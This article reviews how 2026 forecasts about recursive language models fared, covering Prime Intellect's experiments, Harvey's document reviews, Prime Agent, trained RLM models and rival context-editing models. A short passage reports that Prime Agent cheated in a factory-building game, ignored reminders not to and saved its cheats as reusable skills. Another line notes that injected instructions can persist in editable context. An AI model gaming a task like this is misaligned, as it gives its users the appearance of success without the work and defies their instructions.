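The phrase comes from the headline of Prime Intellect's post of 1 January 2026. In the more modest subtitle, the company said it would explain "how we plan to manage extremely long contexts". The post predicted that the next major breakthrough would come from training models to manage their own context, which would let AI agents work on tasks lasting weeks or months. Prime Intellect considered the RLM the simplest and most flexible way for models to manage their context.

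The company gave mostly practical reasons. Long inputs are expensive and cause context rot, and the compaction that coding agents rely on loses details that an RLM keeps. In an RLM, the model also divides the work itself, so developers can train it to do this better.

Prime Intellect had a commercial interest in the forecast. According to its investor Intel Capital, it sells computing power, training software, practice environments and sandboxes (isolated machines for running code) to more than 6,000 customers. Anyone training a model to work as an RLM needs all of these. The company also supports Zhang's research, and his profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists it among his organisations.

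### Prime Intellect's own experiments

The post included tests of the company's own version of the RLM, which could run sub-calls in parallel and let only sub-calls use tools such as web search. The researchers ran GPT-5-mini as a plain model, as an RLM, and as an RLM with tips on how to approach each kind of task. Each setting had 50 prompts.

| Test | Task | RLM compared with the plain model |
|---|---|---|
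| DeepDive | Answer obscure questions using web search | Worse without tips, slightly better with them |
| math-python | Solve hard mathematics problems with Python | Much worse |
| Oolong, real | Answer questions about transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games | Much better |
| Oolong, synthetic | Label many short texts, then count the labels | Worse, and worse still with tips |
| Oolong, labels supplied | Count labels that are already there | Much better |
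| verbatim-copy | Copy a text exactly | Better |

The RLM lost on the synthetic Oolong test, the one most like the manager's question about customer messages. When the labels were supplied, it scored perfectly by writing code to search for them, without making any sub-calls. It took much longer than the plain model on every test.

Other models gave erratic results. GLM 4.6, an open model, nearly doubled its DeepDive score when it ran as an RLM. But with the tips that had helped GPT-5-mini, its score fell to just over half the plain model's.

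Prime Intellect attributed most of the losses to a lack of training. It suspected that GPT-5-mini was too used to solving mathematics problems with an ordinary Python tool, though it acknowledged that mathematics might not benefit from sub-calls. Lack of training was a reasonable guess, but Prime Intellect could not test it because none of the models in these experiments had received such training.

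### "The new reasoning models"

A second slogan appeared on 20 April, when the site raw.works published "RLMs are the new reasoning models". EarlyTerms' *RLMs* (2026), a page on a site that tracks new terms, traces the phrase to that post and to an earlier message by Zhang on X. Zhang had written that 2026 "will be all about the switch to RLMs", just as 2025 brought a switch from language models to reasoning models.

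That is a much bolder forecast than Prime Intellect's. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had become standard products of the leading labs. EarlyTerms attributes a surge of interest in April to the slogan, but estimates that searches for "RLMs" in the following weeks peaked at about 259 a month. Several of the related searches it lists are about banking, so some of those people may have been looking for something else.

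If the method became a paradigm, we would expect companies to use it in products, developers to train models for it, and other researchers to build on it, which would be better evidence than search traffic.

### Use in products

By June, anyone who could write a few lines of Python could try an RLM. *Recursive Language Models (RLMs)*, the researchers' software, worked with models from OpenAI and Anthropic and with models on a user's own machine. It also included code for training an RLM, built on Prime Intellect's tools. The method was also available through DSPy and Ax, a similar toolkit. These tools make RLMs easy to use, but they don't show how many people use them.

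The legal AI company Harvey (unrelated to Grant Harvey of eWeek) uses the method for a more demanding task, the review of a target company's documents before a merger. These can run to 80 million tokens. With the infrastructure company Baseten, Harvey built an RLM that loads all the documents into a Python session and sends parts of the review to sub-agents. Across seven models, the RLM increased the share of grading criteria met by an average of 39.1 percentage points. The test is Harvey's own, and the company describes the work as continuing experiments, so this is evidence of serious commercial interest but not of routine use by lawyers.

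In August, Prime Intellect released an open-source coding agent built around RLMs, and Zhang co-wrote the announcement. Prime Intellect's *Prime Agent* compares the agent with the leading laboratories' own coding agents on nine long tasks, each with its long text in a file. The agent beat Claude Code on six of the nine tasks when using Claude Opus 5, and beat Codex on six when using GPT-5.6 Sol.

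Most of the margins were small. The largest was on OOLONG, where Prime Agent scored 94.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex scored 50.0%, but with Opus 5, Claude Code scored two points higher than Prime Agent on the same test. On OOLONG-Pairs, where the RLM had led coding agents by more than 50 points in the May paper, Claude Code and Codex now scored 92.2% and 89.5%, within two points of Prime Agent. The RLM's clearest advantage over coding agents had almost disappeared, although the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable because the later tests used newer models and a different set-up.

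Prime Agent also cheated in a factory-building game, and a recurring reminder not to cheat didn't stop it. It found a command that put materials straight into its machines, and its self-improvement feature began saving better ways of cheating as reusable skills.

No leading laboratory is publicly known to have said that it uses RLMs. Claude Code has a similar feature, dynamic workflows, in which a script starts the helper agents. Anthropic includes it in every paid plan, which makes it available to far more people than are ever likely to install the MIT software. In a November paper, Zhang and two colleagues write that Claude Code and Codex "have adopted these features as well". The resemblance doesn't show that the companies got the idea from the RLM paper, since earlier agents already had most of the components.

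### Models trained for the method

RLM-Qwen3-8B was the first of several models trained to work as RLMs. Zhang's research group later released a version with 30 billion parameters, and Harvey trained a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model to run its document reviews. The most thoroughly tested is RLM-27B, which came out with the November paper.

All of these start from open Qwen models. Prime Intellect noted in August that no model had yet been trained around Prime Agent or its main features, and it expected large gains once one was. Zhang predicted in his Scientific American profile that new models would start to have an effect within a year, which means by mid-2027.

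### Training on short tasks

The most substantial follow-up comes from the original authors. Zhang and Khattab published a post in July arguing that a good harness helps a model apply what it learned on short tasks to longer ones. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) gave the full version in November. It develops the argument of their Mismanaged Geniuses essay.

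Suppose a developer trains a model on files of 200 customer messages. An ordinary model learns to answer after reading all 200, so a file of 20,000 is unlike anything in its training. An RLM learns to write a loop that sends 100 messages at a time to sub-calls. With 20,000 messages, the loop runs 200 times instead of twice, but the root model writes almost the same code and each sub-call still gets 100 messages. Each model call therefore resembles those in training even though the whole job is new, a property the researchers call "locally in-distribution".

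They tested the idea by training Qwen3-30B, a fairly small model, with reinforcement learning on short versions of six tasks, then evaluating it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. In the most extreme case, the hidden-item search from the May revision, the texts ran to two to four million tokens. The plain model often improved fastest in training, but much of the improvement didn't carry over to long texts. The RLM learned more slowly, but its scores on the long tasks stayed close to those on the short ones.

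The RLM needed its sub-calls on OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs, where a model has to judge each line. On the hidden items and on a task about tracing paths through a network, an agent that could write code but not make sub-calls also did well, because the same short program works at any length.

The RLM also did best on new subjects that called for the same strategy. For example, after training on trivia questions, it could use the same method of labelling and counting to sort messages into spam and non-spam.

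In *Welcome to July 21, 2026* (2026), the newsletter The Innermost Loop concluded from the July post that "the model never has to generalize, only the composition does." The November results don't support that. On eight harder benchmarks, most of which called for other strategies, training on the short tasks helped much less with the stronger of two models.

| Set-up | Qwen3-30B, average score | Qwen3.8-27B, average score |
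|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| RLM, no extra training | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| RLM, trained on the short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |
| RLM, reinforcement learning on made-up tasks | 25.0 | 52.9 |
| RLM-27B, trained on recorded runs of made-up tasks | – | 58.5 |

For the weaker model, training on short tasks only brought the RLM back to the level of the plain model. The stronger model gained 2.4 points.

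The made-up tasks worked better. For each benchmark, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 some examples that weren't part of the test and had it work out a strategy, then write new tasks on other material that the same strategy would solve. An RLM then solved these tasks with the strategy as a hint. The researchers kept about 9,500 successful runs and trained Qwen3.8-27B to imitate them. In some tasks, they replaced the sub-calls with ready-made answers so that the root model could practise delegating without running the sub-calls.

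The result was RLM-27B, which needed an average of 6.5 turns per task, compared with 18.4 for the untrained model. It made at least one sub-call in 97% of its runs, up from 43%. Its score rose from 51.4 to 82.0 on LooGLE-v2, which uses texts of at least 500,000 tokens, but only from 64.8 to 64.9 on BrowseComp-Plus. Since the researchers designed the practice tasks with these benchmarks in mind, the results show how to prepare a model for a known kind of job with few resources, but not how it would handle an unexpected one.

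The paper also gives stronger evidence for deeper recursion than the May results did. The researchers chained four tasks so that solving one unlocked the next. RLM-27B solved the whole chain 55.2% of the time. Telling the model to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh RLM lowered the rate to 47.2%, but training it to do so raised the rate to 77.5%.

Some follow-up work came from outside MIT. Hurley (2026), in *Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy*, notes that Ben Burtenshaw reproduced the transfer between tasks with the much smaller Qwen3-4B. Hurley then tested whether a model would carry over a strategy that doesn't fit the new task. The trained model never used the wrong way of combining results more often than the untrained one. One apparent sign of harm, a drop in accuracy, varied in size with the random seed.

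The work may also have changed how researchers evaluate models. LongCoT, the reasoning benchmark from the May paper, now has separate tracks for models on their own and for models inside a harness. According to AI Engineer's account of his talk, Raymond Weitekamp credits his own results and Zhang's with encouraging the change.

### A model that edits its own context

On 30 September, a team from the University of Washington, Meta and MIT published a rival idea, *Context Language Models*. The paper starts from the root model's growing history of code and printed output, which an RLM leaves alone.

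A Context Language Model (CLM) can edit that history. The harness copies the model's current context into a file, which the model can change with ordinary commands. It might delete a failed search, shorten a long result or update a to-do list. On the next turn, the model reads the edited file. The method works with existing models, though training improves it.

The reported gains are largest on long jobs. On ten software tasks of up to 12 hours each, Qwen3.6-27B scored 44.6 as a CLM and 42.3 with compaction, and the CLM used 59% less computing. In a 24-hour job where six agents worked together to speed up connected pieces of software, the CLM version achieved a 65% greater speed-up than compaction for the same money. On BrowseComp-Plus, the CLM beat compaction with 21.5% less computing.

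The researchers compared CLMs with RLMs on BrowseComp-Plus, two coding benchmarks and small memory tasks of their own. The CLM beat the RLM on BrowseComp-Plus, but the comparison was limited. None of the models had been trained for either method. In the memory tasks, each piece of input arrives as a message in the model's context, and a harness isn't allowed to move it elsewhere first, which rules out the RLM's main advantage. The researchers also didn't use OOLONG or OOLONG-Pairs, the benchmarks where sub-calls have helped most. The November RLM paper doesn't test CLMs.

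The CLM researchers point out that the two methods could work together. An RLM could keep a huge input out of the context window, and the root model could clean up whatever it brought in. Editable context adds a risk, because a malicious instruction that gets into the file can stay there from turn to turn.

InfoQ covered RLMs in January and CLMs in October. That same month, *Editing as Language* (2026) took the idea further by training agents to write their edits in a small, purpose-built language. If 2026 had a paradigm in this field, it may have been the broader idea that a model should manage its own context, with the RLM as an early and influential version.

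### How the forecasts turned out

Prime Intellect was right that the method would respond to training. It was also right about the direction of the field, since by the end of the year both coding agents and research systems were giving models more control over what they read and delegate. But Prime Intellect also expected RLMs to lead to agents that work for weeks or months, and no published test has shown this; the 24-hour job was done by a CLM.

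Zhang's "switch to RLMs" did not happen in 2026. The RLM remained a tool for researchers and specialist companies, and the most widely sold products with similar features use other names for them. Reasoning models, by contrast, replaced older products under their own name, and customers noticed the change.

Outsiders can't tell how much the leading laboratories train their models to write programs that call other models. If they do so on a large scale, the forecast was more accurate than the public record suggests, though the MIT paper's influence would still be unclear.
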